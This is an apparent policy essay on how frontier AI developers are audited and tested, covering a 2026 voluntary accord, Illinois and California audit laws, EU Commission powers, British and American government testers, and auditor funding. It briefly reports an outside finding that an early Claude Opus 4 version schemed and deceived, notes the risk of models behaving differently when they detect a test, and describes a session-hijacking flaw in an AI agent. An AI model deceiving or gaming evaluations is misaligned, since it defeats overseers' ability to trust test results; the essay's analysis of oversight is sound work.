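On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its wording. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

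The companies can choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The audit is also fairly narrow, since a company's controls could all operate as intended while its chief executive released a model that those controls had flagged as dangerous. The auditor would then have to rely on the board committee.

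Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will be the first American state to require audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and it goes further than those of California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

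Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment, or its size, depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules ban success fees, but they would not have banned the old audit system in Gujarat, where plants didn't need such a condition in the contract because they could hire a different auditor. Gujarat at least made plants change auditors after three years, and the Illinois audit rules have no such limit.

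The act also does not define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but a joint business group like the one between Anthropic and Accenture might not, and a court or the attorney general may have to decide.

The act gives auditors strong access rights. They can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may make them work on its premises and restrict their notes and copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The report must list the auditors, their conflicts of interest and their methods, and assess whether the developer has given real authority to the senior staff responsible for its controls. That assessment could be quite revealing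 at companies where a safety officer only advises.

The auditor reports whether a developer has substantially followed the act, but doesn't judge whether its models are safe enough. The act requires developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves, so a developer with vague or weak rules could pass easily. Audits happen once a year, so a model may have been on sale for months before an auditor looks at how the company decided to release it.

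Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The published report may matter more to a large developer than the fine.

### Designated and registered auditors in California

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate the auditors but don't oblige developers to hire one.

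SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, calls the scheme voluntary and flexible. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these organisations accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result of the assessment. The agency must also consider whether an organisation is free of the assessed company's control, and it must write procedures for suspending one whose conflicts of interest impair its independence.

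If somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit to one of the scheme's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers a reason to buy audits that no law requires, and to prefer auditors likely to write something that helps the defence. The state's power to suspend a lenient organisation is the main protection against this, and it will work only if the agency can recognise a lenient audit. Engineers from competing AI companies will sit alongside safety experts on the working groups that help set the standards.

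Under AB 1405, from 2029 only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that AI companies need in order to comply with state law. The version in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to evaluate their own work or to seek a job with the audited company during the audit. An audit firm also can't assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.

An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but legislators removed the ban. An auditor can now apply for a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends, so anyone hoping to do so has a reason to please the developer during the audit. The ban might have discouraged some good people from becoming auditors, since developers employ so many of the experts. A shorter ban, perhaps of six months, would have kept some of the protection.

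### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe, with extra duties for the most powerful models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, as well as doing their own tests. The developer still picks the evaluator. Developers can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The exemption for a failed search is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it also lets a shortage of evaluators weaken the requirement.

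The Commission's powers do not depend on the developer's consent. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the largest penalty in Illinois.

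However, a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release. Like OpenAI's board committee, the Commission has to notice a problem and step in. The Commission also promotes AI, and its AI Office both enforces the rules and supports European AI companies. Most of the largest developers are American, so wanting to help European industry gives the office little reason to go easy on them, but this dual role might be more of a problem with a European developer.

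### Government testers in Britain and the United States

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its job is to give the government a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It is not a regulator and doesn't certify models as safe.

The UK department that runs the AI Security Institute also has the job of attracting AI investment and getting AI into public services. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute, which had been the AI Safety Institute, and announced in the same press release that it would work with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute tests Anthropic's models. There is no public evidence that the partnership softened a test, but the department has reasons to stay on good terms with companies that its testers may need to criticise.

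Because the institute is publicly funded, it does not lose income when it upsets a developer. But no law requires developers to let it test their models, so it depends on their cooperation as much as METR does. Nor does any law require ministers to publish its results.

The British institute's American counterpart belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Late that year the two institutes published joint tests of new models from both companies.

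In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and rewrote its mandate. The center makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluates dangers to national security. It is also the industry's main contact in the government and represents American interests against what the department regards as burdensome foreign regulation. Its position is similar to that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but because the center doesn't issue licenses, it has less power to misuse.

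That September the center published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may well have been right, but the choice of what to publish is a problem, because a department that promotes American companies will find it easier to publish bad news about their foreign rivals than about the companies themselves.

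President Trump's order of June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", aimed to promote both innovation and security. It set up a federal review of powerful models before release, and EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists reducing burdensome regulation among the order's goals. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the time allowed for review was cut from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 in the signed order, after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

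Thirty days may be enough for a prepared team to look for known dangers, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprise, such as a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Whether outside findings have changed a release

In the clearest case, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised against using it, inside the company or outside, because it found that the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the system card, the document that describes a model's tests. The company said it had traced much of the behaviour to a fault in training and largely fixed it, and it released a later version.

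This case shows that an outside finding can reach the developer in time and that the developer may publish it. It's weaker evidence that Anthropic would obey an outsider, because Apollo tested an unfinished version and Anthropic could fix the fault without abandoning the release.

Government testing has also led to fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse, and some led to changes.

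Each of these findings improved a product that the developer then sold. No well-documented case shows a developer abandoning a finished model, or delaying it for long, because an outside tester objected. The federal government reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release, but the public doesn't know whether the review changed anything. OpenAI says it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests.

Outside testers may have more influence than this record suggests, because a developer that expects METR to test its model may fix problems beforehand without announcing it. But the record would also be sparse if testers usually arrived too late to make a difference.

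### Limits on what testers could publish

Developers have often controlled what outside testers publish. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that this wasn't true of its other published reports. The disclosure helped readers judge the report, but they couldn't know what METR would have written without the condition.

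In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic then became more open in its talks, and METR's final terms were much better than its early confidentiality agreements. METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose limits on access. An evaluator with METR's reputation can apparently bargain for better terms, but a newer one that needs its first big client may not be able to.

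Trade secrets make disclosure difficult because the details of how a developer trained a model may be both commercially valuable and essential to judging its risks. Publicly explaining a security flaw could also help attackers. Anthropic's safety framework partly addresses these problems. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, if the company significantly redacts a risk report on a "highly capable" model, an independent third party reviews it. But Anthropic decides whether its redactions are significant.

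### Who could pay and assign the auditors

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model. Donations have worked for METR, but they may not cover a full set of yearly audits, and donors can lose interest or have their own views about AI.

Governments could instead copy the Gujarat experiment, using a levy on large developers to pay for randomly assigned auditors and a second team to re-check their work. Re-checks would be easier than in Gujarat in one way, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, whereas waste water changes from week to week. The second team could still get different results from the same copy if it prompted the model differently, so both teams would need to record their methods in detail.

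None of the American arrangements described here includes a levy or random assignment. There are three serious objections to them.

Assigning auditors at random would be difficult because few organisations are qualified. By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had named only six evaluating organisations between them, counting Faculty and Accenture as one, and METR was working for both. Several are specialists, so a random draw might send biologists to investigate deception. Limiting the draw to qualified candidates might leave only one or two. A regulator could instead start by letting the developer propose an auditor but requiring official consent to appoint or dismiss one. The auditor could then write a harsh report without worrying about next year's contract. Assignments of several years would suit this work better than annual ones, since Krell's objection about the volume of documents applies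 even more to a new team.

If an official assigns the auditors, developers may object on grounds of secrecy, because they would have to open their files to people they didn't choose, who may work for a competitor the next year. OpenAI and Anthropic have already weakened this objection by letting METR work inside both companies. The on-site rules in Illinois would work equally well for an assigned auditor.

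California's government agency estimated that an early version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate covered a register and a way to report misconduct, but no audits. Auditing costs more. If each developer needed a six-person team at $500,000 a person per year, including overheads, a levy would have to raise $3 million per developer. That is 0.6% of the $500 million revenue at which the Illinois duty begins, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. The levy would be a heavy charge on a small developer, which is a good reason to keep the Illinois threshold.

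Someone in government would also have to run the pool of auditors. The Commerce Department has the most testing experience in the United States, but it also promotes the industry, and an official who wanted to help American developers could do so by choosing which audit firms qualified for the draw. A state attorney general has no duty to promote the industry but employs few people who could tell a good AI auditor from a bad one.
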